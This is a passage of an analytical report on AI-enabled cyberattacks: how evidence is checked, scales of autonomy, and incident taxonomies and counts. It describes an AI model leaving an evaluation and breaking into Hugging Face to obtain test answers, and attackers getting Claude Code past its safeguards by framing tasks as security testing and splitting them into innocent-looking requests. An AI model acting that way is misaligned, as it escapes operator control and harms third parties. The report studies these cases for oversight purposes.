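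The total of 24 is not a sensible count of AI-enabled campaigns, because the last group includes attacks on the pharmacy chain London Drugs and the utility Nova Scotia Power. According to the catalogue, nobody claims AI was involved in those. They were included to test whether the benchmark's software could break a conventional attack into innocent-looking requests. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the abstract refers to "24 real-world cyber-incident campaigns", and a reader who relied on it could easily misreport the total as a count of AI-enabled attacks.

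The appendix lists 35 reports, 18 of them graded as directly observed. The number 18 can therefore mean either the observed cases in this longer list or the observed and uncertain cases combined in the shorter one.

### From single cases to trends

Even a well-proven case of AI use in an attack doesn't show that AI has made attacks more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, has a table that separates "confirmed AI capabilities" from "potential AI involvement" in trends from 2024 to 2025.

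The table lists confirmed use of AI in real phishing and deepfake operations, and rates AI as very likely to have contributed to their increase. It also lists confirmed use in influence operations, but rates a contribution there as only "likely". The evidence is thinner for the theft of data and passwords, where there are "indications" that AI can help attackers. One source recorded an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, but the table rates AI's contribution to that trend as limited and probably secondary to other factors. The rating for the development of attack tools is similar.

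Bengio and colleagues are cautious because most of their evidence comes from incident reports and security companies, which "rarely allow for confident attribution". An increase in attacks might result from AI, from unrelated changes or from better detection. To show that AI caused it, researchers would need to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI, which they can't do from a provider's logs.

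The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) was more confident in a later report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), which concludes that AI has enabled attackers to magnify the reach and impact of traditional attacks. One emerging trend it lists is agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In one of its examples, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into poorly protected devices in February. But GAO credits its examples to "analysis of industry reporting", the same kind of source that made Bengio and colleagues cautious. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge.

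### Whether outsiders can check the evidence

All 13 directly observed campaigns in the FragBench catalogue come from reports by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft, which all sell AI and have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful and their safeguards as effective. Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' accounts of what their logs contain. *The rise of AI in cyber threats*, by the IT company Advania, criticises Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign for a lack of evidence.

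Providers can publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of malware files, so that other companies can search their own networks for them. Anthropic's September report includes indicators for the Russian-speaking operator and notes that Microsoft had separately described the same method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi. This overlap is good evidence that the attacks happened, but much weaker evidence that AI agents rebuilt the malware, because the rebuilding happened on the attacker's side.

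Indicators also cannot confirm that AI was not used in an attack. Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it studied. To check this, an outsider would need access to those models' logs and some assurance that the search was good enough. A provider could hold all the evidence of an attack and still miss it. In Mehta and colleagues' benchmark, a safety filter that judged one request at a time did little better than chance, partly because they had built the data to get past such filters, while detectors that linked a user's sessions did far better.

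Outside analysts can also work with the provider. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the techniques of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Verizon's annual report on data breaches includes some of the results, in a form that other researchers can compare with their own. But Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger banned group because it had enough detail to assess them, and publishing results through Verizon does not in itself allow Verizon to audit the logs.

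Evidence from outside the AI providers is easier to check. Ukraine's national cyber response team described LameHug, and anyone with a copy of PromptLock could read its prompts. ESET had published the PromptLock samples' fingerprints, and its mistake about their origin lasted about a week. A wrong conclusion from private logs could last much longer, because few people would be able to notice it.

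It would be more thorough to let independent reviewers read the logs, as METR can for Anthropic's own test incidents. This would be harder for criminal misuse, because reviewers would have to see customers' private conversations and perhaps evidence in open police investigations. They would also need a sample of accounts the provider had not banned, to find cases it had missed as well as confirm those it had caught.

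## Levels of autonomy, from assisted to autonomous attacks

Proof that attackers used AI does not show how much the AI did by itself. One criminal may ask a chatbot for advice and type every command, while another starts an agent and leaves it to work overnight. Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies, researchers and journalists announced at least five "first" attacks that AI had carried out largely or entirely on its own. They could call each attack a first partly because they measured autonomy in different ways.

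### Automation and autonomy

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld. An autonomous system adapts to situations that its designers never explicitly programmed it to handle. By this definition, the 2017 WannaCry worm, malware that copied itself from machine to machine, was automated. It reached more than 200,000 systems without anyone directing it. But worms of that kind carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks use. An AI agent that fails to get in through one flaw can look for another.

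Other definitions include human control. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) describes automation as following predefined rules while people keep a significant degree of control. WannaCry fits this description poorly because it followed fixed rules, but nobody controlled it after its release. The ability to adapt and freedom from human control are therefore separate properties. An agent can also adapt without being free from human control, for example if it invents its own attacks but waits for permission to launch them. Much of the disagreement about real attacks comes from treating these two properties as one.

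### The scale from 0 to 5

Mayoral-Vilches proposes six levels of autonomy for security tools, adapted from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that grades driving automation.

| Level | What the person does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no tools | Everything | Nothing | Impossible in practice, since even a text editor is a tool |
| 1, manual tools | Makes every decision | Runs the specific commands it is given | Metasploit |
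| 2, LLM-assisted | Carries out and supervises every action | Suggests strategies and writes code | PentestGPT |
| 3, semi-automated | Handles unexpected situations, checks results and plans repairs | Scans, exploits and reports in well-defined scenarios | AutoPT, Vulnbot |
| 4, cybersecurity AI | Oversees the work and guides strategy in complex cases | Plans, scans, exploits and suggests repairs with minimal help | CAI |
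| 5, autonomous | Nothing | Handles all security tasks in all conditions | None |

The scale was partly a response to marketing. The company XBOW advertised a "fully autonomous" penetration tester that needed no human input, and the product reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site that pays people for finding security flaws. But XBOW staff reviewed the reports before submitting them. According to Mayoral-Vilches, a system is not at Level 5 if a person can veto it at any point, and it is at Level 3 at most if it has to wait for a human click. The distinction is useful, but Mayoral-Vilches is not neutral, since he works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, the only tool he lists at Level 4.

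The boundaries between levels are also loose. A follow-up paper, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), groups the levels into automation (0 to 2), augmentation (2 to 4) and agency (4 to 5), so a Level 4 tool can be either a partner in joint decisions or an independent agent. The first paper called CAI "semi-autonomous" in practice, but four months later *CAI Fluency* listed the "CAI autonomous system" as an example of agency.

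The scale suits hired testers better than criminals because one of the four tasks it grades is mitigation, meaning countermeasures against the flaws found, which criminals have no reason to develop. On a strict reading, few attacks could therefore get past Level 3. Level 5 also requires breadth as well as independence, because the system must manage every task in every condition. An agent that could break into websites without human help but could not attack anything else would not reach it.

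### Definitions based on approval

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) grades events rather than tools, coding each event for the highest level of independent action the AI showed in it, regardless of what the product's maker advertises. The four codes are assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. An event counts as approval-gated only if a consequential action or a connection to a tool required explicit confirmation.

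Three cases show the boundaries of the other codes. In EchoLeak, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked on it. Kumar and colleagues code Copilot as an assistant here because the leak happened during an exchange the user had started and Copilot had no continuing task of its own. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues code the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task a user had given it. The Remoteli bot, from 2022, was fully autonomous because it ran in a continuous loop, choosing and publishing text in response to what it read online, and nobody approved the posts.

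A higher code doesn't mean a more capable or more dangerous system. The Remoteli bot only published text, while the Replit agent could destroy a company's data. The rate of real harm also didn't rise steadily with autonomy when Kumar and colleagues adjusted for how cases came to light. Across the whole catalogue, the adjusted rates for the four groups were between 34% and 45%. Without that adjustment, among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, somebody suffered real harm in 8% of the assistant cases and 54% of the fully autonomous ones. But researchers reported most of the assistant cases as flaws before anyone was hurt, while more than half of the fully autonomous cases came to light as real attacks or accidents.

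A definition from the study of warfare also depends on human approval. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a state-authorised system that picks its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions "without real-time human approval of the individual engagement". This excludes two of the best-known state operations, the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian intelligence hid a back door in a software company's updates, and the 2015 attack that cut off power to parts of Ukraine. Forensic evidence indicates that human operators directed the actions in both. The definition includes Industroyer, the malware that blacked out part of Kyiv a year later.

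The definition does not require adaptation, so WannaCry and another self-spreading program, NotPetya, count as autonomous weapons even though both followed fixed rules. Mayoral-Vilches would call them automated. Chinese hackers kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years in the Volt Typhoon campaign, which Nayak and colleagues also include. They observe that no operator reviews a set of targets continuously for that long. That is surely true, but gaps in supervision do not show that software chose the actions.

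### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They got Claude to take part by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

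In the full report, Anthropic attributed "80 to 90 percent of all tactical work" to the AI and estimated the human share at 10% to 20% of total effort. Tactical work excludes choosing the targets and building the framework. In a shorter post for general readers, Anthropic omitted the word "tactical" and wrote that the AI had performed 80% to 90% "of the campaign". It also wrote that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign, a figure that is not in the full report. A day later, Anthropic corrected the post's claim about speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

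Neither version explains how Anthropic calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on the unit used. If Claude sends a thousand requests and a person approves five of them, Claude has done over 99% of the work measured in requests. The full report gives times for two examples. Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes. It spent two to six hours on a stolen database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%.

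| Measure | What Anthropic reported | Label it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Largely autonomous |
| Share of decisions | People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six critical points | Human-directed |
| Need for approval | Claude needed permission to exploit flaws and to use stolen credentials, and people decided which data to keep | Approval-gated or semi-autonomous |

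The share of decisions is the least clearly defined of these measures. People made the critical decisions, but Claude made many smaller ones, such as which passwords to try on which systems and which stolen files had intelligence value. Nobody has counted them, and a count would mean little without a way to weigh a choice of password against a choice of victim.

The three definitions also give different results for the campaign. On the scale from 0 to 5, the compulsory approvals put it at Level 3, although Claude's coverage of nearly the whole attack looks more like Level 4. Under the registry's rules, the campaign could be coded as approval-gated, but semi-autonomous seems better because Claude took consequential steps between approvals. In the database example, it created a hidden account and downloaded the data before anyone reviewed its findings.

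Whether the framework was an autonomous cyber weapon depends on what counts as an engagement. If an engagement is an attack on one organisation, the campaign doesn't qualify, because people approved each attack. If every machine inside the organisation is a separate engagement, much of the campaign might qualify, since Claude often chose which internal systems to test. The first reading is more natural because people had picked the victims by name.

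### The criticism and Anthropic's reply

Many security researchers objected that they could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all off the shelf. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, welcomed the disclosure but noted that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene". Her objection is the most relevant to autonomy because it concerns who made the decisions, which indicators such as server addresses would not show.

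Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives instead. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does compete with developers of open models, and Meta competed with Anthropic, but these commercial interests don't establish how much of the attack Claude carried out.

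In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, disputed the wording and called the campaign "a hybrid model", closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Part of the reasoning was that Claude had invented credentials and people had to correct it. Errors alone are weak evidence against autonomy, since an agent can act independently and still make mistakes, but these errors gave the attackers a reason to keep checking Claude's work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely coordinated them.

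Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. Claude listed the systems it had found, then waited for a person to review them before continuing. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but said it still needed a human operator, which was "why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. This helped those partners, but the public still could not check the 80% to 90% figure.

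### Attacks reported since

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that AI had carried out from end to end. Several claims of such an attack followed within months. In July, the security company Sysdig announced the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent, which it named JADEPUFFER. According to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026), the agent explored the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data with no human "directly steering the attack". Under that description, a human could still have chosen the victim and started the agent.

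The intrusion at Hugging Face, which the Cloud Security Alliance also called a first, became public the same month. In August, TechRadar published *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*. Its summary describes a "fully autonomous vulnerability hunting attack", which could mean much less than a complete break-in.

Google made the fifth claim on 16 November. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers ran the first attack with no human in the loop at any stage. The hackers' system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", monitors updates to widely used software, identifies the flaws they fix, and writes and launches attacks on those flaws. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and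 education websites.

This is a stronger claim to full autonomy than Anthropic's, because nobody had to approve the step from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The system would be fully autonomous under the registry's rules, but it would fall short of Level 5 because, as described, it specialises in flaws that software makers have just patched. Google did not name a state behind the attack, so the definition of an autonomous cyber weapon can't be applied yet. People were still involved, since somebody built the system and a configuration file contained instructions for its user on where to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation".

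Many attacks fall between assisted and autonomous. In one that Google investigated, an attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and agents then ran the scans. The instructions were fixed in advance, like an automated script, but the agents corrected errors as they arose. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched this large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Using many agents doesn't make an attack autonomous, because they could all need the same person's approval to act. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that mixed autonomous and AI-assisted attacks.

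### The Toronto worm

The clearest demonstration of an attack that both adapts and runs without people is a laboratory worm built at the University of Toronto, which plans a separate attack for each machine it reaches. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the "encoded logic" of older worms, whose programmers choose the attacks in advance, with "generated logic", which a language model produces during the attack. The worm uses a freely downloadable model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When it takes over a machine that has one, it installs a copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that model. Because the worm runs the model on machines it has taken over, no AI company could cut it off by closing an account.

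The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common vulnerabilities. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.) The worm also read published advisories while it ran and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, which WannaCry could not have done.

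The worm's designers still did much of the thinking beforehand, though none of it was for a particular machine. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and write faulty attack code, so the team built software that divided the attack into phases, stored discoveries and supplied advice on hacking techniques when the model needed it.

The experiment was a research demonstration, and nobody has shown that the worm would do as well in a real company. The researchers chose the vulnerabilities and left out features for avoiding detection. Without those features, the worm might not last seven days on a network with an alert security team, but a criminal would have no reason to leave them out.

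Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, nevertheless call the worm "even more concerning" than OpenAI's test incident. This is wrong as a comparison of harm, because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company while the worm never left its laboratory. The claim is more persuasive as a point about classification, since rules that identify dangerous AI by the computing power used in training would probably miss a worm built on a small model. They want criteria that also cover autonomy, tools and the setting in which people use an agent.

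### Whether one scale can serve tests and attacks

Before a test begins, testers decide what role humans will play. They can forbid all help or, as Meta did with its small models, give the agent the answer whenever it fails a step, and the transcripts show whether they followed their rules. A test's level of autonomy therefore depends mostly on its design. The level means little without the score, because an agent that solves one trivial puzzle alone has had as little help as the Toronto worm.

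Investigators have to work out the human role after an attack. Anthropic wrote that the pace of the espionage campaign "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The pace does show that nobody typed each request, but an ordinary script is just as fast, and speed cannot show whether a person was watching or could have stopped the attack. Recovered attack software shows what a system could do without approval, but not whether its owner supervised it during the attack.

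Human involvement means something different in real attacks than in evaluations. Attackers may keep approval steps because the AI is unreliable or because they want to limit political risk, so an attack with human approvals does not prove that the AI needed them. In an evaluation, the agent works alone because the rules require it, so the result does not show that a criminal would trust it to work alone.

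A test can also become an attack, as happened at Hugging Face. The human role in that intrusion is better documented than in most criminal cases because OpenAI had the transcripts. But a single autonomy scale would put the planned test and the unplanned break-in at the same level, although the operator had authorised only the test.

A short set of shared questions would work better than a shared number. Investigators and testers could both record who chose the target, which steps had to wait for a person, whether the system changed its approach after a failure, and who built the tools around the model. Testers can answer all four from their own records, but investigators often can't, so they could mark an answer as unknown, as Kumar and colleagues do when a source doesn't settle a point. In Google's November case, who chose the target is still unknown, because the stolen data indicate which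 websites the attackers targeted but not whether a person chose them.

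## Incident taxonomies, databases and counts

Researchers can't count AI-enabled cyber incidents until they have sorted them into categories. The totals depend on both the taxonomy, which supplies the categories and the rules for assigning them, and the incident database, which collects the events. For example, the AI Incident Database has one record for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor has at least ten.

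### What a taxonomy has to do

Each event should fit exactly one class so that totals add up. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, regard this as unsolved, because classes that cover everything without overlapping may be too broad to be informative. Classes can also become outdated. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind current language models. Sidhu and colleagues are less worried about databases that use several taxonomies at once, since one can describe causes and another harms.

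Different people should also give the same event the same code. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each label 90% of cases as accidents. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so if they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

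Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked three or four people per topic to judge whether database entries matched a precise description. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for AI chatbots. A language model agreed with the people somewhat better than they agreed with each other (0.69 and 0.81), but the samples were too small to show that it was as reliable. Neither topic involves cyberattacks, and classifying those may also require judging who intended what.

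Bieringer and colleagues tested their taxonomy by having three team members tag existing incidents. The three disagreed about the type of harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an attack would also work on other AI systems. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record in their registry of agent incidents, but they report no agreement figure because that person could see the original labels. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has two people classify each incident independently, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

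A taxonomy is also little use if nobody can answer its questions. Bieringer and colleagues' form has more than 25, including where the model's training data and weights came from. Hugging Face could not have answered those on 16 July, when it did not know which model had attacked it. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy had a field for whether an event had caused harm or nearly caused it. The AI Incident Database lists 100 incidents under that field, and the answer was unclear or unknown for 44 of them. Kumar and colleagues could not tell from their sources how safeguards had performed in 390 of 487 records.

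Optional fields in incident databases often stay empty. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that most entries in the AI Incident Database contain only basic details, such as the date, the deployer and the harmed parties.

### What the main taxonomies classify

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents: a coder records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". CSET's taxonomy classifies harm as tangible, such as injury or financial loss, or intangible, and requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour.

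The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed its two taxonomies for risks, and others later applied them to incidents. One classifies causes by whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other divides risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Software assigned the categories on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, and the MIT AI Risk Repository also uses a language model to classify the database's reports for its own incident tracker.

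Bieringer and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems, as does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques from the non-profit MITRE. Sophos counted 84 techniques in the November 2025 version of ATLAS and found that it covered attacks using AI only peripherally. Sophos' taxonomy covers both kinds of attack, dividing cases into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. It is meant to help analysts label new cases quickly before they turn to a more detailed framework such as ATLAS.

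| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Can it record an evaluation that became an intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical cause of a failure | Only the failure, since it has no category for a test |
| CSET | Kind of harm | Yes for the harm, and the first edition also separates accidents from deliberate acts |
| MIT | Cause and risk domain | Indirectly, through "pre-deployment" |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Attacks on AI systems | It has a field for testing, but excludes AI used as an attacker |
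| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI | No, unless the agent attacked another AI system |
| Sophos | Malicious use and malicious targeting | No, because both categories assume malice |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent failures and attacks | Yes, by combining several fields |

The testing field in Bieringer and colleagues' form records whether people found an attack through red teaming or scientific analysis, or as part of "an exploited breach". This seems to be the right thing to record, but the field treats testing and breaches as alternatives, and the Hugging Face intrusion was a breach that began in a test. The case would probably fall outside the scheme anyway, because the scheme does not yet cover agents.

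Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by separating how an event came to light from whether anyone suffered a real consequence. A research demonstration can therefore count as realised harm. In one of their records, a demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

### One intrusion in three schemes

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment of an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. They took private data and credentials. Neither company had authorised the intrusion.

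The table applies three schemes' published definitions to those facts. None of the codes comes from the schemes' own coders.

| Scheme | Codes | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | AI as cause; unintentional; pre-deployment, at least for the unreleased model; subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | The AI as the source, and its conflict with the developer's aims | The break-in and its victim |
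| Sophos | Nearest match: malicious use, AI-orchestrated intrusion | An agent that broke into a network | The absence of a malicious operator, and the test |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent acted; safety failure; realised harm | Real damage with no adversary | The test, except in the written description |

Several of these codes are debatable. MIT's subdomain 7.1 includes reward hacking, which fits agents that stole the answers to a test, but the incident could also fit 7.2, which covers dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, or 4.2, which covers cyberattacks. MIT defines intent by whether the outcome was expected "from pursuing a goal", without specifying whose goal. The intrusion could therefore be coded as unintentional, because OpenAI did not expect it, or as intentional, because the agents broke in on purpose.

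The codes also depend on when somebody assigns them. On 16 July, a coder using MIT's scheme could reasonably have named a human as the cause and chosen 4.2, in the domain for malicious actors. Five days later, OpenAI's announcement would have changed the cause to AI and the domain to system failures. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the same announcement would have changed the event from an attack "in the wild" to a safety failure, a class they reserve for events without an adversary. If nobody updates the record, statistics will count an AI failure as a criminal attack.

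The core fields in these schemes don't record whether the owner of the affected system had agreed to a test. Two yes-or-no fields would fill much of the gap by recording whether the operator was running an evaluation and whether the target's owner had authorised the action. For Hugging Face, the answer would be yes to the first and no to the second. Both questions are easier to answer than one about the model's goals, although the victim may not be able to answer the first until the operator comes forward.

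### How the databases admit cases

The AI Incident Database accepts allegations that an AI system was involved in harming people, property or the environment, or in nearly doing so. Its editors do not independently rule on every factual claim, so they can record an event while the facts are still in dispute. A record therefore does not prove that the event happened as described.

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe the same incident. *Incident 1604*, the Hugging Face intrusion, has 12 reports, from Hugging Face's first disclosure to later investigations. Its title mentions that the intrusion happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, which the three schemes above mostly leave out. The entry lists OpenAI as both the deployer and a harmed party, which is reasonable because the agents also broke into OpenAI's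 own systems.

The OECD separates incidents, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an incident in the AI Incident Database but normally a hazard in the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database lists the UK AI Security Institute's July test as an incident, although the institute found no resulting harm. The test would better fit the OECD's definition of a hazard.

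The OECD's monitor works mostly without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its data from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group and write the entry. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views.

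This process split the Hugging Face intrusion into at least ten entries between 20 July and 6 September. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), which came before OpenAI had identified itself, recorded harm to property. A day later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) recorded disruption of critical infrastructure instead. The monitor also counted OpenAI's response to the intrusion as an incident, in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

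The OECD monitor classifies nine of the ten entries as incidents and one as a hazard. The summary of the hazard, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), describes a model escaping, accessing Hugging Face's servers and disrupting its work, but the explanation beneath it gives the absence of harm as the reason for the label. The monitor also mistakenly combines separate events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) merges cases from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one incident.

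Mengesha and colleagues attribute much of the duplication to the monitor's rolling four-day window, because it may count related articles more than four days apart as separate events. That would explain many of the later entries, but not the two from 20 and 21 July, which are only a day apart. The software probably counted OpenAI's announcement as a new event.

### An 89% rise recorded as one incident

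In February 2026, the monitor added an entry about a report by the security company CrowdStrike. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* repeats the company's claim of an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks and labels it an "AI Incident". (Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others.)

A claim about many attacks therefore added one to the total, just as a single break-in would. The entry gives no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 100 attacks to 189 or from 10,000 to 18,900. Any of those attacks may also have its own entry if it made the news separately.

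The explanation for the label describes AI both as the attackers' tool and as their target. Sophos warns against this kind of mixture, arguing that a headline such as "AI-related incidents are up 300%" is meaningless if the figure counts both a phishing email written by a chatbot and a coding agent that accidentally installed compromised software. The two problems need different defences, and one could be growing while the other shrinks.

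### Why more entries need not mean more harm

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The OECD had not necessarily found six times as many events, because some of its entries were duplicates or articles about general patterns. They searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

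With the AI Incident Database, the problem is that a single entry can cover a huge number of cases. For the same question, it had 2 matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries about broad patterns accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Incident counts depend on the unit chosen. Anthropic counts its models' break-ins as four incidents, but counting runs would give seven, and counting affected systems would give even more. Kumar and colleagues merged 602 candidate records into 487, but each record counts once however many victims it had. Their totals also depend on who publishes. One researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and excluding that site raises the share involving real harm from 24% to 31%.

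Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts combine how often people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A case enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI's role, records it and discloses it, and the database's maintainers then find the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of these six steps, the database would contain fewer than 2% of all cases.

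Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because a constant reporting rate cancels out when researchers compare two periods. But the reporting rate for test break-ins changed during 2026. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, and one of the incidents it found dated from January. A count by date of disclosure would therefore show a jump that summer even if such incidents were just as common in the spring.

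### Monitoring questions, exposure and abstention

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise monitoring question that has four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. It takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, E, and the risk event defines the harm, H. Analysts estimate both for two periods and compare the change in harm per unit of exposure:

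ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

A negative result means that each unit of exposure has become less harmful. For example, reported crashes of autonomous vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5, and the formula gives 0.64 − 1.19, or about −0.55.

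The two trends together place a question in one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Autonomous vehicles are on the "mitigating" trajectory, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The labels describe only a problem's direction, so a "receding" problem can still be very large.

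Analysts should use direct measurements where they exist, then combinations of indirect sources, then expert estimates. They should abstain if the experts can't agree or if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, such as from 10 cases to over 1,000. The software that searches incident databases also abstains if either period has fewer than three full matches. When estimates are uncertain, a simulation draws many possible values for harm and exposure and gives each trajectory a probability. Weak or contradictory trends increase the probability of "unclassifiable".

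A missing estimate is not evidence that nothing is wrong. Declining to give an estimate may seem unhelpful to an official who has to make a decision, but the label shows which data somebody would need to collect.

### Why the trend in attacks on banks is unclassifiable

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI-enabled attacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. They asked how many of the attacked firms suffered data breaches each year. The available figures conflict.

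| Measure | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 1 | 2 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 3 | 4 |
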